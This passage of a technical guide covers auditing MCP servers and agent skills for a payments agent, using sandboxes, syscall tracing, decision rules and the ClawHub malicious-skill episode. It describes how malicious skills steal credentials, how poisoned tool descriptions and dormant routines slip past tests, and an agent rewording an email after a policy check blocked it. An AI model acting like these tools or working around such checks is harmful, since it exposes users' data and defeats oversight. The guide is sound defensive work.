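Containers are also easy to set up badly. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP servers, describes a server that takes over its host through a shared folder, and another that uses its access to the container software to start a more powerful container. In 2026, misconfigured test environments let AI agents reach real systems, so the isolation needs a test too. Before each audit, the auditor can run a harmless program that tries to contact an outside address the company controls and to open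 a marked file on the host. Both attempts should fail, and both should appear in the log. If an attempt is blocked but not logged, the recording is faulty.

The machine needs false data that looks real. For the payments agent, this includes a bank key that gives access to no account, a login for a test copy of the accounting database, and a few invented suppliers with unusual names and amounts, such as "Zebra Test 7731" and 412,073 cents. If that name turns up in a file or message where it doesn't belong, the auditor can tell where it came from. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) puts a different marker in each possible source (environment variables, files and the arguments of calls), so that the auditor can trace a leak to its source.

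The auditor should also plant a false key file that the tool has no reason to open. The machine should hold no real credentials, even for convenience, because a tool under test might use them.

### Blocking connections without losing the evidence

The sandbox should block all outbound connections and log the host and port of each attempt. It needs its own name server, because a program usually looks up a host's numeric address before connecting. If the lookup fails, the program may give up before trying to connect, and the log will show no attempt. The name server should answer lookups inside the sandbox and forward none of them, because a forwarded lookup can carry data out.

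A tool whose connections are blocked may never reach its next step, such as downloading a program and running it. Bühler and colleagues point out that the sandboxes built into coding agents stop an attack at its first forbidden action and so hide whatever would have followed. The auditor can therefore run the tool a second time with a stand-in server, also inside the sandbox, that accepts every connection and saves what it receives. If the tool encrypts its traffic, it has to trust the server's certificate, which the auditor can install on the machine.

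A simpler method is to intercept web requests. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a sandbox whose interceptor logs every request an MCP server sends to outside services. The log is easy to read but covers only web traffic, so it should supplement a record of all connections.

### Calling every tool

The auditor takes the list of tools from the running server and calls each one with three kinds of arguments. For `write_report` they could be:

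| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Normal | A valid report name, a short summary and eight suppliers |
| Boundary | No suppliers at all; a very long summary; a name that already exists |
| Malformed | No name; text in place of an amount; a name that includes a folder |

Malformed arguments matter because error handling is often the least tested part of a program. For instance, a tool may send its developer a crash report that includes the arguments that caused the crash.

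Software can generate many of these calls from the schema. Tan and colleagues' system puts a marker in each text field, the path of a marked file in each field that looks like a path, and the first listed value in each `enum`. For safety, it skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest writing, deleting or running something. That's sensible for a survey of strangers' servers, but an audit for hidden writes especially needs to call those tools. They can't do much damage on a disposable machine with false data.

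The auditor should also call the tools in sequence without restarting the server. According to *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), an agent application usually keeps one local server running for the whole session, so the same process receives the inputs of every call. A server could store a bank account number from the first call and send it out during the fifth. The auditor could detect this by putting a different marker in each call's inputs.

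### Recording below the tool

A tool's own log is not good evidence of what the tool did, because the developer decides what goes into it. The agent's log can also be incomplete. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a skill whose script uploads the user's private keys and then does its intended work. The agent's log contains a single line, which shows only that the script finished successfully.

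Recording system calls at the operating system level gives a fuller record. A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file, make a connection or start another program. In the same example, the system calls show a program opening a private key and then connecting to an unknown host. The recording also covers every other program that the script starts.

On Linux, one way to record system calls is eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. *AgentSight* (2025) explains that the kernel first checks that each program will finish and can't corrupt memory, and that the monitoring slows the system very little. eBPF can also intercept encrypted traffic when a stand-in server can't. Bühler and colleagues ran 12 tasks with and without their monitoring tools and found no significant difference in running time, though with ten runs per condition they could have detected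 only a large one.

The record should include name lookups, connections, new and changed files, deletions, new processes, and reads of the planted files. System calls contain numeric addresses, so the auditor also needs the network log to match them with host names. Bühler and colleagues start recording only after the dependencies are installed, because they study the agent's behaviour. An auditor should also record the installation, as a separate run, because install scripts can open connections and write files too.

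### An example trace

Suppose the auditor tests the corrected `write_report`, with an account that can write more widely than the final one will. This is an invented and much shortened record of one normal call:

```
1  read     /opt/plainchart/settings.toml                   ok
2  lookup   usage.plainchart.example                        answered by sandbox
3  connect  usage.plainchart.example:443                    blocked
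4  create   /home/tool/.cache/plainchart/unsent.json        ok
5  create   /srv/payment-reports/payments-2026-10-07.txt    ok
```

Line 5 is the report. Lines 1 to 4 come from `plainchart` and its usage report. When `plainchart` can't send the data, it saves the data to a file in a hidden folder to send later. That file contains "Zebra Test 7731" and 412,073. In a second run with a stand-in server, the message the server receives contains the same values.

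Let *R* be the set of recorded effects, *D* the effects that the sheet declares, and *N* the reads that any program of this kind needs, such as loading its own libraries and settings. The auditor calculates

*R* \ (*D* ∪ *N*).

Line 5 is in *D* and line 1 is in *N*. The remaining lines record an undeclared connection, the lookup that preceded it, and an undeclared write outside the reports folder. Whoever decides on the launch will have to deal with both the connection and the write.

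*N* should contain only reads, but an auditor who is tired of long logs may add too much to it. Even a connection that the server makes at every start needs a line on the sheet.

Both runs are needed because each shows an effect that the other doesn't. If the stand-in server accepts the data, `plainchart` has nothing left to save, so the write in line 4 doesn't happen.

### mcp-sec-audit: nine out of nine

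The toolkit mcp-sec-audit combines a code scan with this kind of run. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard built it to check MCP servers before deployment. Its parts are:

- **Static rules.** A rule file lists keywords and patterns for each capability, such as writing files or running commands, with a weight for its severity. The scanner searches Python code and tool descriptions for them.
- **A container.** The server runs in Docker.
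- **A fuzzer.** This program, which sends unusual inputs to find faults, opens an MCP session and calls the tools with hostile arguments.
- **A kernel monitor.** It uses eBPF to record system calls, file access and connections, and another component works out from the log which capabilities the server used.

The toolkit multiplies its confidence in each capability by that capability's weight and adds up the results. It converts the total, which is out of 100, to a risk level of low, medium, high or critical. Its report also includes advice, such as mounting folders read-only.

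Huang, Huang and Milani Fard tried a static scan and a dynamic run on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The static scan, which can't read JavaScript, flagged two, and the dynamic run flagged all nine.

| Server | Language | Static score | Dynamic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| File workspace | Python | 29.0 | 48.5 |
| Wikipedia | Python | 15.0 | 34.2 |
| Malicious code execution | JavaScript | 0 | 65.3 |
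| Secrets and personal data | JavaScript | 0 | 62.3 |
| Indirect prompt injection (two servers), malicious tools, misleading name, outdated packages | JavaScript | 0 each | 60.7 each |

The score of nine out of nine shows that a kernel monitor works whatever language a server is written in. But the experiment included no harmless servers, so a program that flagged everything would have scored the same, and the result doesn't show whether the toolkit can distinguish dangerous servers from safe ones.

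The scores make this worry more serious, because five JavaScript servers with quite different faults all scored exactly 60.7 and the other two scored only slightly more. A misleading name or an outdated package doesn't necessarily cause unusual behaviour when a server runs. The monitor probably recorded something that all seven servers do in that container, such as starting processes and opening files. Running a few ordinary JavaScript servers would have settled the question. The paper also reports an average increase of 36.2 points from static to dynamic scores, but the scores in its table give 52.2.

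The paper also reports a 100% detection rate on samples from MCPTox, Wang and colleagues' collection of poisoned tool descriptions, but that rate excludes samples without an explicit sign of any capability. Across all 491 samples, the scanner flagged 367, or 74.7%.

The risk levels are a more practical problem. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard suggest that a company's build system reject any server rated critical. But the highest score among the MCPTox samples was 49.05, which is medium, and none of the nine vulnerable servers was rated above high, so all of them would have passed. A weighted total is also a poor basis for this decision because a single undeclared connection to an unknown host matters even if the tool does nothing else. Comparing the record with a specification sheet avoids this problem.

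### Harmless runs as controls

Other groups did include controls. Bühler and colleagues tested five malicious skills, each with a harmful script, and ran each skill five times with the instruction to use the script and five times without it. Their system applies four general rules to the system calls:

1. Don't read credentials.
2. Don't change or delete files outside the working folder.
3. Don't run programs from untrusted places or gain privileges.
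4. Don't contact hosts that aren't on the task's list.

The 25 control runs caused no alerts, although most still had the harmful script in the folder. In the other 25 runs, the agent carried out the attack 18 times, and the rules caught 14 of those. These numbers can't be generalised far because there was only one skill for each type of attack, but this system's alerts clearly depend on what a skill does.

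All four misses involved the same skill. Its script changed the settings of a local code repository so that a later upload could go to the attacker. The change was inside the working folder and the agent never uploaded anything, so no rule applied. A specification sheet could have caught the change, because the settings file wouldn't be among the expected writes.

The best control for a skill is the same task run without it, because a skill works through a model that may explore folders or contact websites without being prompted by the skill. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) runs each task four times, with and without the skill in both an ordinary environment and one with an added decoy, such as a false credential. It removes any effects that also occur without the skill, then checks whether the remaining ones are part of the skill's advertised job.

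Li, Ying and colleagues tested a skill that promised to delete temporary files only after the user had confirmed. They put marked files in the folder and didn't confirm. The files disappeared in the run with the skill but stayed in the run without it. Another skill, advertised as a read-only dashboard, had a setup script that let every user of the machine write to a shared folder. A scanner that used a language model to read the packages had rated both skills as normal.

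On a benchmark of harmful and clean skills, this method caught 96.1% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the clean ones. A public scanner from Cisco that had a model read the package caught 97.0% but wrongly flagged 53.7%. The method took about two minutes and 190,000 tokens of model input per skill, which is reasonable for the handful of skills that a payments agent might use.

### Finding the proper file scope: MCP-FSD

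The subtraction needs a declared scope, but most public servers don't have a specification sheet. MCP-FSD, a system by Huang, Tang and colleagues, infers a scope for each tool's use of files. A language model drafts a policy from the folder and settings the server starts with, the parameters that accept a path, and the tool's description. The software then adds any paths in the tool's code that the code needs in order to run, and divides the result into folders the tool may change and folders it may only read.

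Let *E*(*t*, *a*) be the files that tool *t* reads or writes when called with arguments *a*, and *B*(*t*) the access that its job justifies. The tool is at fault if, for some arguments that an attacker could influence,

*E*(*t*, *a*) ⊄ *B*(*t*).

One such call proves the fault, but correct calls can't rule it out, however many there are. To look for such a call, MCP-FSD places a false credential outside the inferred scope and a harmless marked file inside it. A model proposes arguments that might reach the credential. The software then replays the calls in three cases.

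| Case | Call | Sandbox | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful | Off | The response contains the false credential |
| 2 | Harmless | On | The tool works normally |
| 3 | Harmful | On | The response doesn't contain the credential |

The first case shows that the fault is real. The second checks that the sandbox hasn't broken the tool, and the third checks that the sandbox stops the harmful call.

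Huang, Tang and colleagues began with 21,097 listed servers. They could start and classify 4,806, and their static scan flagged 2,818. They found 150 combinations of a tool and a policy that passed all three cases. For 136 of these, the evidence was an exact match with the planted text. For the other 14, it was another sign, such as a file the tool had written.

The best-known example is Anthropic's Git server. Its `git_add` tool, which selects files for the next saved version of a project, also accepted files from outside the project. A second tool, which displays the selected changes, then returned the contents of those files. Neither call alone would have revealed the contents, which is a good reason to test sequences of calls. The flaw has since been fixed.

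The three cases don't test whether the inferred scope is right. The software puts the credential outside the policy it inferred, then checks that a sandbox enforcing that policy protects the credential. If the policy is too narrow, legitimate access will count as a fault, and if it's too wide, the test will miss some faults. Huang, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how accurate these policies are. A company that has written its own specification sheet doesn't need to infer the scope, and can use the sheet as the policy in the three-case replay.

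They also focused on file reads and didn't search systematically for unauthorised writes. A tool's response often reveals what it read, but a write can succeed without appearing there. In one extra test, a project name in the arguments made a tool create a file outside its storage folder. To catch such writes, the auditor has to compare the file system before and after each call.

### Turning the record into restrictions

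Once the auditor knows what a tool needs, the company can configure the operating system to block everything else. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends read-only files by default, write access only to named folders, a list of approved network destinations, and no credentials inherited from the host. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that servers shouldn't run under the administrator's account. *MCP-38* advises dropping every special kernel privilege that a container can have.

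A Docker configuration for `write_report` could look like this:

```yaml
services:
  write-report:
    image: write-report
    user: "10001:10001"
    read_only: true
    cap_drop: [ALL]
    security_opt: ["no-new-privileges:true"]
    network_mode: none
    stdin_open: true
    volumes:
      - /srv/payment-reports:/srv/payment-reports
```

The tool has no network access. It doesn't need any, because the host's operating system connects to the file server and the agent application exchanges messages with the tool through its standard input and output. The tool can change only the reports folder. Write access to that folder would also let the tool overwrite existing files, so the restricted file account still has to prevent that.

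`pay_supplier` needs to connect only to the bank's payment service and the accounting database, and it needs no writable folder. This kind of restriction applies to a whole process, so if one server offers both tools, `write_report` can also reach the bank. Tools with different needs should therefore run as separate servers.

The list of destinations should come from the specification sheet, and the record should show where the tool's behavior differs from the sheet. Generating the list from the record would keep the tool working, but it would also approve the connection to `plainchart`'s developer. If the sheet allows a destination that the tool never contacted, somebody should check whether the tool needs that destination before removing it, because the tests may have missed the feature that uses it.

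After applying the restrictions, the auditor repeats the three cases. A normal call should still save a correct report, but the undeclared connection and extra file write that `write_report` made without restrictions should now fail. The normal call might fail too. If `plainchart` stops with an error when it can't save its unsent data, `write_report` also stops, and repeating the cases lets the auditor find this out before a payment run.

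### What a run can miss

**Untried paths** are the largest gap. Tan and colleagues compared what 33 servers claimed to do with what they did in a test.

| | Server connected or tried to | No sign of a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Description suggests outside connections | 5 | 14 |
| Description doesn't suggest them | 4 | 10 |

An audit is meant to find servers like the four that made connections their descriptions didn't suggest, though the software may have misclassified some of those descriptions. It is more worrying that the test detected connections from only five of the 19 servers whose descriptions did suggest them. If a short automated test misses most of the connections that developers mention openly, it will probably miss many hidden ones too. Some of the other 14 servers needed a real account or particular arguments, which an auditor with a proper test system can supply.

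SkillSentry's results support the same conclusion. When Li, Ying and colleagues ran skills without first reading the code for trigger conditions, they caught only 8% and 4% of the harmful ones on two benchmarks, down from about 95%. These percentages appear to come from groups of about 25 skills, so the exact values are uncertain, but the drop is very large. The auditor should therefore use the code audit to choose the test calls. If the code checks for a certain file or setting, the test machine should have it. When a condition can't be met, SkillSentry marks the behaviour as unresolved, which is more accurate than counting it as safe.

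**Delayed behaviour** is harder to provoke. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* notes that routines can stay dormant throughout tests before deployment. The auditor can keep recording for some hours after the last call, restart the server and move the clock forward, but nobody can try every date and condition, so the restrictions have to stay in force after launch. If `write_report` still has no network access when a dormant routine activates, the routine can't send anything out.

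Some tools won't run at all. Tan and colleagues located 91 servers from a list of 100 popular repositories but completed a basic test on only 35. Most of the others failed to build or start. A company can usually make more progress with a single tool it wants, but if it can't run the tool in isolation, it has no record to compare with the sheet.

Finding a marker in the output proves a leak, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that nothing leaked. Tan and colleagues' software recognises a marker in several simple encodings but misses it if the tool has encrypted, compressed or summarised the text. An undeclared connection should count against a tool even if the auditor can't read what it sent.

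### Servers that somebody else runs

If the tool runs on its publisher's machine, the company can observe the responses and how long they take, but it can't record the files the tool writes or its other connections. In July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers that were reachable over the internet and tested 414 of them from outside. The rest rejected every request, replied in an unusable form or had gone offline.

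The tests revealed 68 vulnerabilities that Padilla checked by hand and registered as security advisories. At the time of writing, 19 were public and 49 were confidential to give the developers time to fix them. The tests covered only faults that an outsider could trigger, so a server that quietly copies its users' data to another company would have passed.

The evidence is also less direct than a system-call record. One server would fetch any web address it received. Padilla gave it the address of an internal cloud service that can hand out credentials, and the response took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. Padilla concluded from the delay that the server had reached the service, which is plausible, but a kernel monitor would have recorded the connection itself. Padilla worked alone and hasn't measured how often the automated tests raise false alarms, so the 68 confirmed cases are more reliable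 than the longer lists of suspected faults.

Testing other people's live servers raises an ethical problem that a sandbox avoids. Padilla ran no tests that could overload a server, limited simultaneous connections to shared hosting services, and didn't use or bypass any credentials. As evidence of a database fault, Padilla used the size of the response and kept none of its content. Developers had 90 days before publication.

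These precautions reduced the risk of harm, but the owners hadn't agreed to the tests. Padilla's justification is that anyone could reach the servers without logging in. This is a reasonable defence for research that led to fixes, but being able to reach a server isn't the same as having permission to test it, and even a harmless test command runs on someone else's machine. A company choosing a supplier doesn't need to rely on that argument, because it can ask the publisher for a test server and written permission, or for a copy to run itself. For a tool that handles payments, it should insist on the copy.

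## Deciding whether a tool may launch

The audit of `write_report` recorded an undeclared connection and an undeclared file write, and somebody now has to decide whether the tool can launch anyway. The company should write its decision rule before it has any findings, because people can find a reason to accept almost any finding once a contractor is waiting to be paid and the tool seems to work.

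### Which findings block a launch

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The tool connects, or tries to connect, to an undeclared destination | Block |
| It creates, changes or deletes something outside its declared scope | Block |
| It reads a credential it doesn't need | Block |
| Its description gives instructions about unrelated tools or files | Block |
| Part of the audit failed or never finished | Block until there is a result |
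| The sheet allows access that the tool never used | Fix or written exception |
| Nobody has read the code of a dependency | Fix or written exception |
| The tool doesn't check an argument, but the gateway does | Fix or written exception |
| The tool produced an effect that the sheet declares | Record |
| A scanner raised an alert that a reviewer has explained | Record |

An attempt counts even if the sandbox stopped it, because auditors use the sandbox to find out what the tool would do outside it.

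Nobody should be able to grant an exception for a blocking finding. If the company wants the tool to have the access that caused the finding, the tool's owner can change the specification sheet instead. An exception only lets one finding through, while changing the sheet also changes the network settings, the gateway's rules and the tests, and forces the owner to write down which data will go where.

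Applying the rule doesn't require anyone to guess the developer's motives, so a block isn't an accusation. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, compared the declared and actual behaviour of skills across a whole registry. Most skills did something they hadn't declared, and the vast majority of these gaps came from sloppy documentation.

For the middle group, a written exception should include the finding, the reason for the exception, the control that limits harm in the meantime, an expiry date and the name of the person accepting the risk, who shouldn't be the developer. For example, the financial controller could accept a dependency in `write_report` whose code no one has read for 30 days, because the tool runs without network access. An exception without an expiry date will probably become permanent.

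### Applying the rule to `write_report`

Both blocking findings come from `plainchart`: the usage report and the hidden file of unsent data.

The simplest remedy is to **remove the dependency**. The contractor can replace it with a few lines of code:

```python
def bars(amounts: dict[str, int]) -> str:
    largest = max(amounts.values(), default=1)
    return "\n".join(
        f"{name:<20} {'#' * (40 * cents // largest)}"
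        for name, cents in amounts.items()
    )
```

The company could instead **declare the host and restrict the tool to it**. The owner would add the host, the data it receives and the hidden file to the sheet, and the network settings would block all other destinations. This is the right choice for a tool that needs an outside service, such as a currency converter that fetches exchange rates. For `write_report`, it would mean sending confidential prices to an unknown third party to produce a bar chart. Even with the restriction, the tool could send that host any data it has.

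The contractor should fix the code before the tool launches, with the container's lack of network access as a second line of defence. The container alone would block the connection for now, but the tool would still try to send the data, and it would succeed as soon as someone ran it on another machine or relaxed the settings.

Whichever remedy the company chooses, the auditor has to audit the new version. For the version without `plainchart`, this means reading the changed code and repeating both sandbox runs. The record should now show only one write, the new report. If another package also sends usage data, the repeated runs may reveal it.

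### Enforcing the rule in a build pipeline

A build pipeline is a series of automatic steps that turns source code into a released program. It can apply the decision rule to every version, including the one that someone wants to release late on a Friday. The steps for a tool could be:

1. Build the tool from an exact version of its code and dependencies.
2. Scan the code and the tool's definition.
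3. Run the tool in the sandbox with the prepared calls.
4. Compare the recorded effects with the specification sheet.
5. Apply the decision rule, and stop if it fails.
6. Add the tool to the list from which the gateway offers tools to the agent.

The comparison needs the sheet in a form that a program can read:

```yaml
tool: write_report
owner: financial-controller
connections: []   # the operating system connects to the file server
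creates: ["/srv/payment-reports/payments-*.txt"]
changes: []
deletes: []
credentials: []
```

The rule itself is short:

```python
def may_launch(audit, exceptions, today):
    if not audit.complete:
        return False
    for finding in audit.findings:
        if finding.level == "block":
            return False
        if finding.level == "fix" and not any(
            e.covers(finding) and today <= e.expires for e in exceptions
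        ):
            return False
    return True
```

A language model can help produce the findings, but it has no part in this function, so a favourable assessment from a model can't cancel a recorded connection.

A developer who can edit the sheet, the exceptions or the pipeline's settings can get any tool through, so changes to those files should need approval from the tool's owner. Enforcing the register of approved tools matters just as much. AWS warns that many companies keep the register as a document but don't enforce it, and their agents keep finding and using tools that nobody has reviewed.

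### How a weighted score hides a fatal finding

The pipeline could instead reject any tool whose total risk score is too high, as the developers of mcp-sec-audit suggest. Suppose the limit is 70 out of 100, with these invented weights:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared connection (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Declared file writes (25) | 0 | 25 |
| Declared connections (20) | 0 | 20 |
| Declared commands (30) | 0 | 30 |
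| Total | 30 | 75 |
| Decision | Launch | Reject |

The launch decision depends mainly on whether a tool does anything it shouldn't, but the score adds up how much the tool can do. As a result, Tool A passes despite secretly sending data to an unknown host, and Tool B fails although it does only what its sheet declares.

Raising the weight of an undeclared connection to 71, so that it alone always exceeds the limit, would create a blocking rule that's harder to read than one stated directly. A score is still useful for deciding which tools a busy reviewer should look at first.

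### ClawHub before it had a review

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its public marketplace for skills. At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish on ClawHub, according to The Hacker News.

In early 2026 the security vendor Koi examined all 2,857 skills on the marketplace and judged 341 of them, or 11.9%, malicious (*clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*, 2026). An OpenClaw agent did much of the searching, and a researcher checked every finding. Koi sells protection against such packages, but its report lists every skill by name, so others could check the result.

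Of the 341 skills, 335 appeared to belong to one campaign. Their instructions told the user to first install another program, which was malware that stole passwords and other data. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that a single account had published more than 300 infected skills. Even without a scanner, a limit on how many skills a new account can publish would have slowed that account.

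The decision rule could have stopped these skills, and different parts of the audit would have found them. One skill posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's credentials to an outside address, so a sandbox run would have recorded two blocking findings. Two others contained working code for searching a betting market and a hidden command that gave the attacker control of the machine. The command ran during an ordinary search, so a test call to the search function would have triggered it, but a reviewer who checked only the installation scripts would have missed it.

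A sandbox run might have recorded nothing in the main campaign, because the malware wasn't in the package and the user had to download it. To catch it, somebody had to read the instructions and treat the download as an undeclared effect.

OpenClaw's first response was a button for reporting skills. ClawHub automatically hid a skill after more than three users reported it. This helps, but it relies on people noticing the problem, perhaps after they have installed the skill.

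By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen below 8% because the marketplace grew even faster. The new malicious skills included fake security scanners.

The Hacker News cites an analysis of 3,984 ClawHub skills, which found that 283 (7.1%) had critical flaws that exposed credentials in plain text to the model and in its logs. These flaws came from carelessness rather than malice, but a company should still refuse to launch a skill that has one.

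### The review that followed

In February, OpenClaw began to send every published skill to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google. OpenClaw describes the process as follows:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into one archive and computes its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that changes if any file changes.
2. If VirusTotal has already analysed an archive with that hash, ClawHub uses the existing verdict.
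3. Otherwise it uploads the archive, and a language model reads the instructions and scripts to work out what the skill does.
4. A harmless verdict leads to automatic approval, a suspicious one adds a warning, and a malicious one blocks downloads.
5. VirusTotal scans all active skills again every day.

The model was Gemini 3 Flash (VirusTotal, 2026). The daily scans matter because a skill can change after approval. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, from August, describes attackers who copied existing skills and added malicious code later.

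An obvious weakness of this review was that the scan ran after publication. OpenClaw also told users that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe. It warned that a skill could use ordinary language to make an agent do harm without matching any known malware, and it said it expected false alarms.

The warning was justified. Unit 42 studied the marketplace from February to May and found new skills still using a server from the earlier campaign more than three months after its exposure. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills, two of which stole data from Macs.

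That month OpenClaw announced a stricter process with the chip maker NVIDIA, which required checks to finish before a skill was published. Three scanners examined the skill: VirusTotal, OpenClaw's own static analysis and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risks such as hidden instructions and excessive permissions. ClawScan, an AI agent, then received their results and rated the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

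OpenClaw also published the results for 67,453 skills, and the three scanners seldom flagged the same ones. All three flagged only 468 skills, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one scanner.

| Scanner | Flagged among all 67,453 skills | Flagged among the 206 that ClawScan rated malicious |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 (7.7%) | 150 (72.8%) |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 (48.7%) | 14 (6.8%) |

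If SkillSpector had flagged skills at random at the same rate, it would have caught about 100 of the 206. OpenClaw says the scanners look for different things, and that SkillSpector finds skills with broad powers rather than known malware. This explanation is plausible, and it's another reason not to base a decision on the number of findings. One skill had 173 findings from SkillSpector, but ClawScan rated it suspicious rather than malicious.

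These figures can't establish which scanner is best. The 206 verdicts are ClawScan's own, and nobody has confirmed them independently. ClawScan also had the scanners' results as input, so VirusTotal may look good partly because ClawScan relied on it.

OpenClaw has since changed the process again. By July, it treated VirusTotal's results only as supporting information. As of late November, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner, and ClawScan's analysis. The main check is whether a skill's name, description, permissions and content are consistent. Separately from the audit status, ClawHub gives each skill a risk level that measures how much power it has. This is much better than a single score, because a skill with a lot of power can be useful, and a skill can be misleading even if it has almost no power.

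A company that takes skills from ClawHub could treat the statuses like this:

| ClawHub's status | Meaning | Response in the company's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | No visible issue above low risk | Start the company's own audit |
| Review | The user should read the findings first | A named person reads them before the audit |
| Warn | A high-impact concern or warning signal | Stop, unless the owner can explain the finding |
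| Malicious | Nobody should install it | Stop |
| Pending or Error | There is no complete result | Stop until there is one |

A "Pass" from ClawHub can't replace the company's own audit, because ClawHub hides low-confidence findings from the public summary and has no access to the company's specification sheet. OpenClaw doesn't present an audit as a guarantee.

Tencent's scanner can't inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent fixes the problem. This rule is worth copying, because scanning only the remaining files could produce a clean report for a skill that was never fully inspected.

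Publishers also need a way to correct mistakes. OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*, from May, let owners request a new scan or appeal. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* now tells the owner of a version flagged as malicious to download the scan results, fix the problem and upload the corrected tool under a new version number. Giving each correction a new number is good practice inside a company too, because each audit then refers to a single version that doesn't change.

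OpenClaw's open-source *ClawScan* (2026) can run several scanners on a local folder of skills and pass their results to a judge, so a company could use it for the scanning step of its own pipeline. The launch decision should still depend on the comparison with the specification sheet.

### What a flag means at different base rates

The value of a scanner's alert depends on how common malicious tools are. Assume a scanner that catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, the share of flags that are right is

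0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

In Koi's first count, 341 skills were malicious and 2,516 were not. The scanner would find 307 of the malicious skills and miss 34. It would also flag about 126 harmless skills, so 307 of 433 flags, or 71%, would be correct. The table repeats the calculation for a marketplace of the same size with fewer malicious skills. The last row uses the share that ClawScan rated malicious.

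| Malicious share | Found | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.9% | 307 | 34 | 126 | 71% |
| 1% | 26 | 3 | 141 | 15% |
| 0.3% | 8 | 1 | 142 | 5% |

The scanner is equally good in all three rows. As malicious skills become rarer, the number of false alarms hardly changes, so reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless skills. If each false alarm takes half an hour to review, 141 of them take about 70 hours. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also start to dismiss the real ones.

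Adding scanners doesn't automatically help. In OpenClaw's data, about 35,600 skills, more than half of the total, were flagged by at least one of the three scanners. A marketplace that blocked only skills flagged by all three would block at most 468. It would let through at least 192 of the 206 skills that ClawScan rated malicious, because SkillSpector flagged only 14 of them.

A company with four tools can investigate every false alarm in a day, so missed malicious tools matter more. At Koi's rate, about 1.4% of the skills that the scanner doesn't flag (34 of 2,424) would still be malicious, which is too many for tools that handle payments.

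The blocking findings in the decision rule are less sensitive to base rates. If the sandbox records a connection to an undeclared host, that connection happened, however rare malicious tools are. An incomplete sheet can still cause a false alarm, but then the sheet needs correcting anyway.

### What the guidance asks for, and what is binding

AWS's guidance comes closest to a launch procedure. AWS recommends that a company complete a documented security review before giving an agent a tool or the MCP server that hosts it. The company should then register the tool or server with a fixed version, a classification of the data it handles, and an expiry date for the review. AWS also warns against treating a server on someone else's machine like a local tool, because the network and the other party's login system and data handling all add risk.

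OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common security risks, has a list of the top ten risks for agent skills. ClawScan uses it to look for problems such as prompt injection, exposed credentials and unsafe execution. The list helps auditors check that they haven't missed a whole type of risk. It doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable for a particular tool, so a company still needs its own decision rule.

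None of this guidance is binding by itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes its AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary too. A customer or an insurer can make such guidance binding through a contract, and a marketplace can enforce its own rules by removing a skill. Existing law still applies to what the agent does. A European company still has duties under data protection law when an agent sends the data.

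### The record an audit should leave

The audit should leave enough evidence for another person to check the decision without asking the auditor. For `write_report`, the record should contain:

- the exact version of the tool, its dependencies and the specification sheet;
- the files that each analyser read, and those that nobody read;
- the test calls and the complete sandbox records;
- every finding, with the decision and the person who made it;
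- any exceptions and their expiry dates;
- the date of the next review.

The company should also keep the records of failed audits. The first record for `write_report` includes the reason the contractor removed `plainchart`, which may stop someone from adding it again next year.

An audit before launch can't show what the agent will later do with the tool. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that a company must be able to reconstruct an agent's actions, and that it can't add this ability after something has gone wrong. The time to check that the tool will produce a usable log is therefore before launch.

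Nian and colleagues describe the result of a later audit as

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*).

*s* is the action, *c* is its context, *ν* records whether the action complied with a given rule, *r* is who or what was responsible, and *σ* is the protection against changes to the evidence. If any of the five is missing, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

Checking a log against a rule can show that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log has too little information to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant log entries contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many entries there are. For example, if the payments agent may pay only approved invoices but the log doesn't record approvals, the company can't use the log to tell whether the agent followed the rule. Before launch, the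 company should check that the log has the fields each rule needs.

Context matters for a similar reason. In one of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent changes the text and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was following the rules or working around them.

The paper proposes an "Auditability Card" with six questions that the developers of every agent system should answer. For the payments agent, the answers could be:

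| Question | Answer for the payments agent |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Every tool call, with its arguments, result, time and the gateway's decision |
| Which phases of a run does it cover? | Successful calls, refusals, retries and employees' approvals |
| Which rules can a program check from the record? | The payment cap, the daily total and the rule on approved invoices |
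| Who was responsible? | The employee who made the request, the agent, the tool's version and any approver |
| What protects the record? | Each entry has a signature and a link to the previous entry |
| What happens if logs are missing? | The bank statement still lists the payments, but not the requests behind them |

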